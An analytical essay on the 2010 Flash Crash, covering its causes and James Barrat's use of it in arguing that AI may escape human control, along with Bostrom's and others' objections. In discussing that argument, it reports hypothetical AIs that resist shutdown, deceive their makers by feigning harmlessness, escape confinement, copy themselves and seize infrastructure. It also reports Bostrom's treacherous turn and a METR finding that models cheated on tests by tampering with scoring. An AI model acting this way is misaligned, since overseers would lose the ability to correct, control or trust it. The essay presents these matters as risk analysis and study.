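# James Barrat on the 2010 Flash Crash as a warning about artificial intelligence

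## What happened in the stock market on 6 May 2010

James Barrat is an American documentary filmmaker and author. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), he warned that artificial intelligence could escape human control and end the human era. Throughout the book, Barrat refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human ability across most mental tasks, and superintelligence (ASI), a machine far more intelligent than any human. Neither existed when he wrote, so he looked for cases in which ordinary software had already outpaced the people in charge of it. One was the Flash Crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share and futures prices fell and recovered in about 36 minutes while computer programs did much of the trading.

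### Futures, liquidity and fast traders

The crash began in a futures market. A futures contract sets the price now for a deal that two parties will settle on a later date. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of the shares of about 500 large US companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 in May 2010. When it expires, one side pays the other the difference in cash, and no shares change hands. An investor who owns many shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-minis and keeping the shares, since the futures position will gain roughly what the shares lose. The E-mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform, and news about the whole market usually moves its price before it moves share prices.

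A market has high liquidity when traders are ready to buy or sell large quantities near the current price. Traders can gauge liquidity from the order book, the exchange's list of unmatched offers to buy and sell. If buyers will take 10,000 contracts close to the last price, a sale of 1,000 barely moves the price. If they will take only 500, the same sale uses up those offers, and the remaining contracts sell at a much lower price.

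Market makers buy from people who want to sell now and sell to people who want to buy a few seconds or minutes later. They profit from the small difference in price and try never to hold much. High-frequency trading firms use automated systems to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they hold positions only briefly. By 2010 these firms did a large part of the work that market makers used to do. The E-mini market had no rule requiring them or anyone else to keep doing it when prices fell.

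### From 2:32 to 3:08

The official account is a joint report published on 1 October 2010 by the staff of two US regulators: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. The report gives all times in New York local time.

Investors were nervous all day, mainly about European government debt. Buyers had been pulling back from the E-mini since the morning, and by half past two the waiting offers to buy had fallen from nearly 6 billion dollars to 2.65 billion.

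At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but the trade magazine aiCIO identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Overland Park, Kansas. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The program sold the 75,000 contracts in about twenty minutes. When the company had earlier sold a comparable quantity, using a mixture of manual orders and programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

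At first, high-frequency traders, other middlemen and arbitrageurs (who profit from price gaps between markets) bought much of what was being sold. The high-frequency traders soon held more contracts than they wanted, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them when buyers were already scarce. The E-mini fell by about 3% in those minutes.

The program's rule made this worse, because trading volume is a poor guide to liquidity. Suppose that 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute. The program sells 9% of that number, or 1,800, in the next minute. Now suppose that the fast traders who bought some of those contracts resell them repeatedly among themselves, raising the volume to 100,000 contracts in a minute. The program then sells 9,000. There are no more buyers who want to own E-minis at the end of the day than before, but the program sells five times as many contracts because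 every resale adds to the volume. The Economist described the same feedback between the fund's program and the fast traders in *What caused the flash crash?* (2010), under the heading "One big, bad trade".

In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. The price fell a further 1.7% in roughly the same seconds. By 2:45:28, offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day.

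Then trading stopped for five seconds. A chain of automatic orders was about to push the E-mini more than six index points in one go, which triggered the exchange's circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far too fast. During the pause traders could enter, change or withdraw orders, but no trade could go through. At 2:45:33 the exchange reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. The price steadied and then began to climb.

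Individual shares fared worse. The arbitrageurs who bought cheap E-minis had at the same time sold shares, or shares in funds that track the S&P 500, which carried the fall from Chicago into the stock market. *High-Frequency Trading*, a Congressional Research Service report, puts the day's deepest fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, at roughly 1,000 points. Many share-trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved abnormally, and these stoppages left some shares with almost no buyers even after the E-mini had begun to recover. Small investors' stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a price falls to a given level, kept arriving. Some of them met only "stub quotes", placeholder offers that market makers post at absurd prices and never expect to honour. Shares in sound companies sold for a cent, and a few other trades went through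 at 100,000 dollars a share.

By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its level before the drop and most shares had recovered. That evening the stock exchanges and the brokers' own regulator agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Shares sold at half their 2:40 price did not meet this threshold, so those sales stood.

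### What the fast traders did

Four economists used the exchange's confidential records to study how each kind of trader had behaved. All four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators had used an early form of their analysis. The December 2010 version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but appeared to have "exacerbated the downward move in prices". The journal version, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* (2017), is more cautious. Its main finding is that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell, which can sound as if it clears them of blame.

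The data cover every E-mini trade in regular hours from 3 to 6 May, by more than 15,000 accounts. The economists sorted the accounts by trading behaviour because traders in this market have no official labels. They classed accounts that traded heavily but kept their holdings close to zero on 3 to 5 May as middlemen, and called the 16 busiest High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. Accounts that ended a day with many more or many fewer contracts than they started with were Fundamental Buyers or Sellers. Those that traded fewer than ten contracts were Small Traders, and all others, including arbitrageurs, were Opportunistic Traders. About 15 High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of all volume on the three days before the crash, and their share was 29% on 6 May.

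To test whether the middlemen behaved differently in the crash, the economists first estimated how their holdings normally moved with the price, second by second:

Δy(t) = α + φ·Δy(t−1) + δ·y(t−1) + Σ β(i)·Δp(t−i) + ε(t), with i running from 0 to 20

y(t) is the number of contracts that the group holds at second t, Δy is the change in that number, and Δp is the change in price. Each β measures how the group's holdings respond to the price change i seconds earlier. The terms in φ and δ account for the group's own recent trading and its tendency to bring its holdings back down, and ε is the part of Δy that the equation does not explain. They then checked whether the coefficients were different while prices were collapsing. Only the response to the price change four seconds earlier was different for the High Frequency Traders, while many coefficients were different for the ordinary Market Makers.

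So the fast traders did not panic or switch strategy. Kirilenko and colleagues also show that these High Frequency Traders tended to sell as the price fell and buy as it rose, getting in just ahead of the move, whereas a textbook market maker buys as the price falls. On the days before the crash, they did 34% of the selling that took up waiting offers to buy, but 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before the price ticked down and only 15% just after. The figures for 6 May were much the same. This strategy was fairly harmless when there were plenty of buyers but could do more damage when there were hardly any, which may be why the two versions of the study are easier to reconcile than they look. Even the later version records that the fast traders' sale of about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause coincided with large further falls.

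The records also show that the middlemen could absorb little of the selling. High Frequency Traders and Market Makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, while the sell order was for 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues compare this with a model by the economists Huang and Wang, in which market makers keep their risks small because standing ready to trade is costly. In that model, a big enough sale can push prices down even without bad news about companies, because buyers step in only once the price has dropped far enough to attract them.

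### Disputes over the cause

On 1 October 2010, the day The Economist published its piece about one bad trade, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton interpreted the same official report differently. In his statement *Crash Cart* (2010), he said there was "no one culprit", since the market was skittish and sellers were already having trouble finding buyers when the fund's order arrived.

CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, objected to the blame falling on its customer. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, that the fund made less than 5% of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and that more than half of its selling took place while prices were rising (CME Group, 2010). CME Group had an interest in finding that its market had "functioned properly", but its figures are compatible with the regulators'. The regulators counted about 35,000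 contracts sold by 2:45, which leaves 40,000, more than half, for the recovery. The share below 5% is also compatible with the program's 9% target, because a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume lags when trading speeds up. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, its share is 4.5%.

Most of the volume behind these percentages came from the same contracts being traded back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues measured the gap between traders who were selling for good and those who were buying to keep. Between 2:32 and the pause, it was 33,944 contracts, almost the same as the fund's 35,000. This comparison makes the fund's order look much larger than the 5% figure does, but it doesn't prove that prices would have held without the fund, because other people would have traded differently too.

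Nanex, a firm that sells market data, blamed high-frequency traders instead. *HFT quote bombardment blamed for flash crash in May* reported its first theory, that someone had deliberately flooded the market's systems with quotes to slow them down. After the official report came out, Nanex argued that the fund had sold patiently, and that other firms had bought its contracts and then dumped them. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* quoted Nanex as saying that the fund's trades were "practically absent during the torrential sell-off". Dave Cummings, head of the high-frequency trading firm Tradebot Systems, disputed Nanex's analysis.

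Better evidence came from the fund's own trading data, which it gave to the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen. Nanex had argued that the fund only placed offers that waited for a buyer, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders were for immediate execution. On the fund's role in the crash, they are closer to Nanex than to the regulators. The brokerage Themis Trading quotes their conclusion that the fund's trades did not directly cause any of the steep falls before the pause. Heavy selling by others followed those trades about 300 milliseconds later, and the price dropped sharply with it. Menkveld and Yueshen called the crash "the product of agent interaction", where an agent is any person or program that trades. If they are right, the fund's order set off the selling that broke the market but did not make up most of it, and the records cannot show which firm caused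 the crash.

In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, whom the joint report had not mentioned, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Sarao traded E-minis on his own account from his parents' house in west London. Everyone in the E-mini market can see how many contracts are on offer at each of the ten price levels nearest the last trade, but not who is offering them. Sarao's software placed large offers to sell a little above the current price, moved them as the price moved so that hardly anyone could accept them, and then withdrew them. Other traders saw many contracts for sale and lowered their own prices. The CFTC also sued him in April 2015, alleging that he ran the program for more than two hours immediately before the steep fall, with close to 200 million dollars of such orders. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to spoofing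 and wire fraud, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the time he had already spent in custody and a year of home confinement.

Sarao's plea establishes that he spoofed, but there are reasons to doubt that his spoofing contributed much to the crash. He used the same methods on many other days without a collapse, and his sham orders were about a twentieth of the size of the fund's real one. They may still have reduced the number of buyers before the fund's order arrived. WatersTechnology reported in *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* that three researchers, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, thought the charges were probably overblown. They found that the unsettled market, the size of the fund's order and the way its program sold were together enough to explain the crash, and they built a simulation in which such orders cause a crash without any news. They also found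 a delay in the market's data feeds that coincided closely with the start of the fall, but could not yet say whether it was a cause or only a symptom of the heavy trading.

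## What Barrat argued from the crash

Barrat saw the Flash Crash as an example of the harm AI could do long before it reached human-level intelligence. Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of Our Final Invention* reports his argument that AI systems caused the crash by exploiting price movements that lasted only milliseconds. According to the summary, these systems were too fast, complex and interconnected for people to supervise in practice, and Barrat's lesson was that AI systems can interact unpredictably, with disastrous results. Shortform paraphrases Barrat and does not quote him, so some of the imprecision about the cause may be the summariser's.

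Barrat himself later used similar wording, though. In his Next Big Idea Club summary of *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025), his second book on AI, he writes that high-frequency trading algorithms triggered the crash, that shares changed hands at "a pace humans could not keep up with", and that investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

### Barrat's account of the cause

The regulators' account starts instead with the mutual fund company's hedge. People at the company decided to make the sale and chose the program to carry it out. That program did not try to profit from brief price movements. In this account, the high-frequency traders made the fall worse but did not start it.

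KUNC's *How high frequency trading is changing Wall Street* (2011) blurred the same distinction as Barrat. It correctly reported that the regulators blamed the fund's sale, but described the fund's software as "automated high-frequency trading algorithms". The fund used an execution program, which splits up an order that someone has already decided to place, whereas a high-frequency trading program itself selects what to buy and sell.

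If high-frequency programs had started the crash by themselves, it would be a fairly clear case of software acting too fast for the people in charge to control. On the official account, however, a person could have made the sale much safer by telling the program in advance to take account of price, as the company had done before. Barrat's lesson about interaction is better supported than his account of the cause, since Menkveld and Yueshen also attribute the crash to interaction between traders.

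### From trading programs to superintelligence

Barrat uses the crash in the opening part of a longer argument, which starts from narrow AI, meaning software that does one kind of task. According to the publisher's description, which Perlego reprints, AI makes "most of the trades on Wall Street" and controls energy, water and transport infrastructure. The Science News review of *Our Final Invention* likewise begins with computers that trade shares and distribute electricity with little or no human guidance.

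Barrat expected such systems to do damage well before anyone built AGI. In Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, an interview about the book, he said this was the new part of his thinking, since others had already warned about superintelligence. He predicted both "mistakes and criminal applications." The Flash Crash belongs among the mistakes, while his example of deliberate harm was Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. According to a passage on Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, he thought Stuxnet had cut the cost of a terrorist attack on the US electrical grid to about a million dollars.

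He expected narrow AI to lead to AGI through software that writes software. Companies have strong economic reasons to want software that is cheaper and more reliable than what people write, and he thought that demand would eventually produce programs better than humans at developing AI. In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), he said that AI developers he had polled some years earlier expected AGI by 2045 on average. His own estimate by then was about 2030, possibly as early as 2025. He expected progress to continue past human level without a pause, because the tools that produced AGI would also produce more capable systems.

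Barrat then introduces the intelligence explosion, an idea from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could, and that machine could design an even better one. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the book, Barrat calls this "a simple and elegant proof".

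Good's argument proves less than Barrat needs. Its premises do not establish how much better each successor would be, or how long each would take to design. They also assume a machine that is already far more intelligent than any human. Good only guessed that doubling the cost would probably be enough to get from a machine of ordinary human ability to that one.

Barrat, in *The Busy Child*, the book's first chapter, fills in the missing numbers with a story. An AI on a supercomputer rewrites its own program every few minutes and becomes 3% more intelligent each time. Two days after the story begins, it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. The sum is ordinary compound growth:

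I(n) = I(0) × 1.03ⁿ

I(0) is the starting intelligence and n is the number of rewrites. A thousandfold increase takes about 234 rewrites, which fit into two days at about twelve minutes each.

The thousandfold increase depends on each rewrite continuing to add 3% and take twelve minutes. If the easy improvements come first, so that each gain is 3% smaller than the one before (3%, then 2.91%, then 2.82%), the machine levels off at about 2.7 times its starting intelligence, however often it rewrites itself. If the gains hold steady but each rewrite needs a week of experiments, the thousandfold increase takes four and a half years.

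In *Our Final Invention*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2014), who speculates in shares, wrote that the book's weakest claim is that an AGI might become superintelligent within hours. Many people who have worked on AGI think this too improbable to deserve much attention, and Peter found nothing in the book to make them reconsider. He wanted Barrat to consider an AGI that takes years to become superhuman, because the speed of the change affects how likely the first AGI is to take over the world. The Flash Crash cannot help settle how quickly an AGI could become superintelligent, because none of the trading programs became more intelligent during the 36 minutes it lasted.

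Barrat thinks a highly intelligent machine would be dangerous because it would not leave people alone. He draws on Steve Omohundro, an AI developer who argued that almost any goal-seeking AI would acquire the same basic drives without anyone programming them in. Barrat lists four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. A sufficiently intelligent system would anticipate whatever might stop it from reaching its goal and act to prevent it. Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot, which would resist being switched off because it could not win games while off.

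Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that a machine whose goal was picking stocks would also try to get energy or money and avoid being unplugged, and that it would "beg, borrow, steal and worse" to succeed. In *The Busy Child*, the AI's makers have cut it off from the internet. It talks its way out, hides copies of itself on other computers and takes control of electricity, communications, fuel and water. This takeover depends on the automation that Barrat's argument starts with, because a machine can seize these systems over a network only if people have already connected them to one.

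Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", according to a biographical note that Barrat found among the papers Good's assistant gave him. Good thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

The crash is direct evidence only for the claim about narrow AI. The fund's program could not look ahead for obstacles, so it is not evidence about basic drives. But the crash bears on one later assumption, that people may be too slow to oversee a machine. Barrat says that for every hour the makers of his imagined superintelligence spend thinking about it, it has incalculably longer to think about them. During the "hot potato" seconds on 6 May, high-frequency traders traded more than 1,900 contracts a second. Nobody could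 have reviewed those trades one by one, even though the programs making them had no general intelligence.

### Accidents without a faulty part

Barrat's second worry about supervision was that people cannot see how neural networks reach their results. These programs, which were already used in financial modelling when he wrote, learn patterns from data by adjusting large sets of numbers called weights. Anyone can inspect the weights and read the output, he argued, but nobody understands what happens in between, so these systems can never be "truly and verifiably" safe.

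Unlike the black boxes Barrat described, the fund's program used a 9% rule that an engineer could have fully understood. That engineer could still have failed to foresee the feedback with the fast traders. I think this makes the crash a stronger example than his remarks about black boxes suggest, because people lost control of a process whose parts were each simple, even though no machine was malicious.

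The sociologist Charles Perrow set out a theory of such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. By "normal" he meant that the accident follows from the way the system is arranged, not that it is frequent. Replacing a valve or an operator therefore will not remove the danger. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, summarise his conclusion that major accidents are nearly unavoidable in complex systems with tightly coupled components, if people run them for long enough.

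Perrow's theory applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one part's failure reaches the others before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how it can fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and the two properties call for opposite remedies. Operators facing an unfamiliar interaction need time and freedom to work out what is happening. Tight coupling leaves them no time, so they have to rely on responses prepared in advance, which cannot cover interactions that nobody has imagined.

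The Conversation's *Flash crash jitters* compares the crash to an accident at a nuclear power plant, mainly because it was sudden and violent. Perrow's theory gives a better reason for the comparison. The feedback between the fund's program and the fast traders was a complex interaction, because each responded to activity the other had helped create. The arbitrageurs and the stop-loss orders provided the coupling by passing the fall on within moments. Perrow also warned that safety devices can make accidents worse. The automatic stops at share-trading firms were sensible protection for any one firm but did harm when many firms stopped together.

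Min and Borch (2021) apply the theory to trading at length in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, drawing on documents, 189 interviews with people in the markets and fieldwork at an algorithmic trading firm. They argue that automated markets combine complex interactions with tight coupling, which makes them prone to large technological accidents, including flash crashes. They also suggest that the industry could use ideas from research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. Careful practice inside a firm can catch that firm's own errors, but it is less clear how it would have helped on 6 May, when the harm came largely from interactions between firms.

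Min and Borch's evidence is good support for the idea that the crash was more than one company's blunder, but it is a weaker basis for forecasting. Interviews can show how a market fits together, but they cannot give the odds of an accident in a particular year, and "if run long enough" does not specify a date. Almost any disaster looks complex and tightly coupled to someone tracing its causes afterwards. A fairer test would classify systems first and then count their accidents.

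Bianchi and colleagues extend the theory to AI in general. They point out that AI is now stable enough for everyday commercial use, and that its systems are highly complex and becoming more so. Perrow's condition also requires tight coupling, and how tightly an AI system is coupled to the rest of the world depends on what its users connect it to. If a program suggests trades and a person places them an hour later, the person has time to notice a mistake, but most of that time disappears if the program places its own orders in a market full of other programs that react to them. On this reading, the danger can rise without the software becoming more intelligent, which supports Barrat's case about narrow AI but does little for his case about superintelligence.

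By 2025 Barrat was using the crash to make a point about war. In his summary for Next Big Idea Club, he brings it up right after warning that AI-controlled weapons could escalate conflicts faster than people can intervene. The parallel is reasonable for speed and coupling, since two armies' automated systems could react to each other much as the trading programs did. The stakes are very different, though, because a missile strike can't be reversed the way the exchanges were able to cancel the most extreme trades that evening.

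## The objection that trading programs are not like a superintelligence

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom shares Barrat's main fear but criticizes the comparison. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he warned that a superintelligent machine could cause human extinction, and he recounted the Flash Crash in a box in the first chapter. But he called that account a digression. He wrote that the programs in the crash "were not particularly intelligent or sophisticated" and that the threat they created was "fundamentally different" from the one that concerned him.

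All of the programs did narrow jobs. Bostrom notes that some trading systems adapt to changing conditions, but that is a long way from designing a better program, the ability that Good's intelligence explosion starts from. The high-frequency programs were fast, but very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent, as the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture.

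The programs also did not try to keep themselves running. None looked for a way round the five-second pause in E-mini trading, and the share-trading systems that stopped did so on their owners' instructions. An AI with basic drives would have treated both kinds of stop as obstacles. The damage was also mostly temporary, although Bostrom puts the peak loss at a trillion dollars of market value.

The psychologist Gary Marcus questioned the drives themselves in a 2013 New Yorker article about Barrat's book, though he did not mention the crash. He thought the flaw in the argument was Barrat's "glib presumption" that a robot clever enough to play chess might also want to build a spaceship. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had never tried to acquire resources. The trading programs resemble Deep Blue in this respect. This similarity doesn't refute Omohundro,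 whose claim is about systems above a certain level of intelligence, and Marcus conceded that machines' goals could change as they get smarter. But it leaves Barrat without an example of the drives in action.

Good's own approach to statistics makes the objection more exact. Barrat describes him as a long-term Bayesian, someone who starts with a degree of belief in a claim and revises it as evidence comes in. In terms of odds, the rule is:

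O(H | E) = O(H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Feedback between a selling rule and some fast resellers is about equally probable whether or not an intelligence explosion is possible, so this ratio is about 1 and the odds of an intelligence explosion being possible stay about the same. A crash like this one might be, say, five times as probable if people cannot supervise fast, connected software second by second as it would be if they can. In that case, the crash raises the odds of that claim fivefold.

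### A difference in kind

Barrat makes the objection harder to answer in *The Busy Child*. To stop readers imagining a machine with human motives, he quotes Bostrom, who calls superintelligence "not just another technology". Barrat agrees and adds that it is "radically different in kind". The trading software of 2010 was an ordinary technology, so if the difference is as deep as Barrat believes, the way that software failed is a poor guide to how a superintelligence would fail.

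The passage comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which ends the same section by warning against predicting the arrival of superintelligence by extrapolating from earlier technologies. Bostrom also saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal was to serve humanity, with no desire to "liberate" itself. Barrat predicts that it will seek freedom from humans, yet he also writes in the chapter that any behaviour people can suggest for a superintelligence is potentially as true as any other. Taken literally, this would rule out predictions from basic drives as well as those from trading programs.

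Barrat could avoid most of this tension by treating the crash as evidence about people, who would react no faster when supervising a superintelligence than when supervising trading programs. What a superintelligence would try to do would remain a separate question.

### From simple programs to clever ones

One possible reply to the objection is that if people could not supervise simple programs that were not trying to evade them, they will do worse with clever ones. This assumes that a clever system would be at least as fast and as well connected as the trading programs, and that its intelligence would not make it easier to control.

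People did have some control in advance on 6 May, through the exchange's circuit breaker and the fund's choice of program, so even the argument's starting point needs qualification.

A system's speed and connections depend largely on what people use it for. Wilks accepted that superfast algorithms had made fortunes in the stock market, but doubted that a superfast teacher or diplomat would be a great success. A very clever system that drafts advice for a committee leaves its supervisors more time than a simple one that sends orders directly to an exchange.

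The assumption about intelligence is harder to judge. In one respect, more intelligence would have helped on 6 May. A system that understood the purpose of the fund's order might have noticed that the same contracts were being traded back and forth, and slowed down. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to help them work out "the real intention of our request", which would reduce the danger from careless wording.

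Peter McCluskey, the share speculator who doubted that an AGI could become superintelligent within hours, raised a similar possibility in the same review. He imagined two ways to give a machine the goal of winning at chess. Its makers could tell it to output moves that lead to checkmate under the rules, in which case turning the planet into computer hardware might help it. Or they could make it ask a human arbiter whether it had won. "Human arbiter" is hard to define in ordinary software, but McCluskey thought that software clever enough to take over the world might also be able to handle the concept. He could imagine either outcome, and complained that people, Barrat included, tend to choose the one that suits their view of the risk. He also wanted the optimists to explain how a machine that had not yet reached human-level intelligence would handle such a goal.

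More recent evidence undermines the hope that a machine will do what people mean once it can tell what they mean. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes AI models from several developers that cheated on tests set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. They exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the set-up to get impossibly high scores. The models showed that they knew users did not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. These examples cannot establish that cheating becomes more common as models become more capable.

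Bostrom thought greater intelligence might make AI safer at first and more dangerous later. In an extract from his 2014 book, published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years of progress with driverless trucks and military drones. Fatal mistakes become rarer as the software improves, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a closed environment, see it behave well and let it out. But it had cooperated only while it was too weak to do otherwise. Bostrom calls the point at which it stops cooperating the treacherous turn.

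This is a thought experiment, but it shows a problem with reasoning from simple programs to clever ones. If the danger can fall and then rise as intelligence increases, nobody can estimate it for a superintelligence by extrapolating from the programs of 2010 or from a long record of safe automation.

### Accidents and opponents

The Flash Crash was an accident, since none of the trading programs was trying to escape anyone's control. Barrat's superintelligence is an opponent that chooses its actions with its supervisors' precautions in mind. He compares it to a person who wakes up in a prison guarded by mice. The prisoner could promise the mice cheese, or protection from whatever the cats are building, in exchange for freedom. Barrat suggests that a superintelligence might also pretend to have turned back into ordinary AI, so that its makers would reconnect it to a network to run diagnostics.

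Safeguards that work well against accidents may do much less against an opponent. Suppose a system has two safeguards, and each fails in one emergency out of a hundred. If the failures are independent, both fail in one emergency out of ten thousand. Accidents can defeat both more often than that, because one cause may disable several safeguards at once. But an opponent will search for the rare case in which both fail, and needs to find it only once. The nearest thing to an opponent on 6 May was a human, the spoofer Navinder Sarao.

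There is some experimental evidence about which kind of failure to expect from more capable AI. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which repeats, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence", which is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures follow no pattern. They tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their failures became. In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions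 but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, although that second trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that future AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

That partly supports using the Flash Crash as a picture of how AI goes wrong. However, their measure compares separate attempts at a task. If a model made a different harmful plan on each of 30 attempts and carried out every one competently, most of the error could count as variance, yet a single such plan might cause a disaster. The commercial models they tested also date from 2025, and none was close to the superintelligence Barrat imagined.

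### Bostrom's lessons from the same crash

Bostrom drew three lessons from the crash. One of them, that simple programs can interact in ways nobody expected, is much the same as Barrat's.

Bostrom also draws a lesson from the instruction that people gave the fund's program. Competent professionals may base an instruction on an assumption that is normally sound, in this case that trading volume is a good measure of liquidity. The program then follows the instruction "with iron-clad logical consistency" even when the assumption is false. Shortform's summary of Barrat emphasizes the speed and complexity of the machines, while Bostrom's lesson would also apply to a slow machine.

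It is also closer to what Bostrom feared from superintelligence. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it does this by being helpful and making money. Once it is intelligent enough, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. The parallel with the crash is only partial, because the fund's program relied on a false assumption about the market that better information could have corrected. Bostrom's AI has its facts right and could know that the sponsor would object, but its goal gives it no reason to care.

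Bostrom's remaining, more hopeful lesson is that automation helped to end the crash as well as cause it, because the people who set up the circuit breaker had foreseen that prices might move too fast for anyone to respond. Barrat and Bostrom agree that human supervision was impractical during the crash. Bostrom concludes that people should install automatic safeguards beforehand.

The circuit breaker had advantages that a safeguard against superintelligence might lack. Its designers knew what to measure, and a runaway price is easy to detect, whereas a superintelligence might disguise what it was doing. Even so, the pause was not enough by itself. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* explains that the market recovered once firms saw the low prices as a chance to buy and reactivated their trading systems. Pausing a dangerous AI would likewise help only if someone knew what to do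 next.

The blogger Grossi (2016), in a post titled *Superintelligence*, gave the digression more weight than Bostrom had and told readers to replace the Terminator with the Flash Crash as their metaphor for the dangers of AI. The Flash Crash is a good metaphor for accidents, which require no malice. It fits less well with a later example in the post, in which an AI ordered to make a million paperclips imprisons or sedates the people who might switch it off.

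Allison Berke (2016), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that it is clear even without a doomsday scenario that making software safe is hard. Her examples were a self-driving car that cannot avoid a collision and how Siri, Apple's digital assistant, should answer a suicidal user. She was reviewing books by Barrat, Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and did not discuss the crash, though the crash would fit her point well.

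Berke also thought that all three books lacked comparisons with technological fears that never came true. She suggested nuclear weapons and space travel, where cooperation, technical limits and safeguards had averted the predicted disasters. McCluskey made a similar complaint about Barrat's analogies, though not about the crash. Barrat's examples of advanced beings meeting less advanced ones all involved Europeans and Native Americans, and McCluskey wanted a wider range, such as Neanderthals meeting modern humans. The same criticism applies to the crash, which is memorable because it went wrong. A fair comparison would include the many days when similar programs traded without a collapse.

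Seth Baum (2013), who knew Barrat and reviewed his book on a Scientific American blog, wrote that narrow AI was "not the big transformative concern". He still suggested a ban on high-frequency trading as a possible first step towards preventing dangerous AI, without explaining how it would help. A ban would have prevented the "hot potato" trading on 6 May, but it would also have removed some of the first buyers of the fund's contracts, and the fund could still have used its program.

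## Whether people can keep control of fast automated systems

Baum's suggested ban makes most sense if the trading programs' speed put them beyond human control. Johnson and Zhao doubted that this happened in the Flash Crash. In *Brave new world*, a paper that the UK government commissioned and published in 2012, they wrote that the crash was slow enough for people to trade while it happened, and that someone with a big enough "stop" button could in principle have halted it. They were more concerned about price jumps that end before anyone can react. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many other activities people take about a second to notice a signal and respond physically.

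### Price jumps too fast for people

Johnson and Zhao looked for such jumps in share prices from many exchanges between January 2006 and February 2011, using data accurate to the millisecond from Nanex, the data firm that had blamed high-frequency traders for the Flash Crash. They defined an extreme event as at least ten price changes in a row in the same direction that together moved the price by more than 0.8%. They found 18,520 that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. They put this at about ten per trading day, but the dates they give imply about 14. In one case a share rose 26% in 25 milliseconds.

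The events that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, in which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Earlier studies had found this pattern in ordinary price changes. The shorter events did not follow it and were far more common. Johnson and Zhao took the change as a sign that only machines were trading at that speed.

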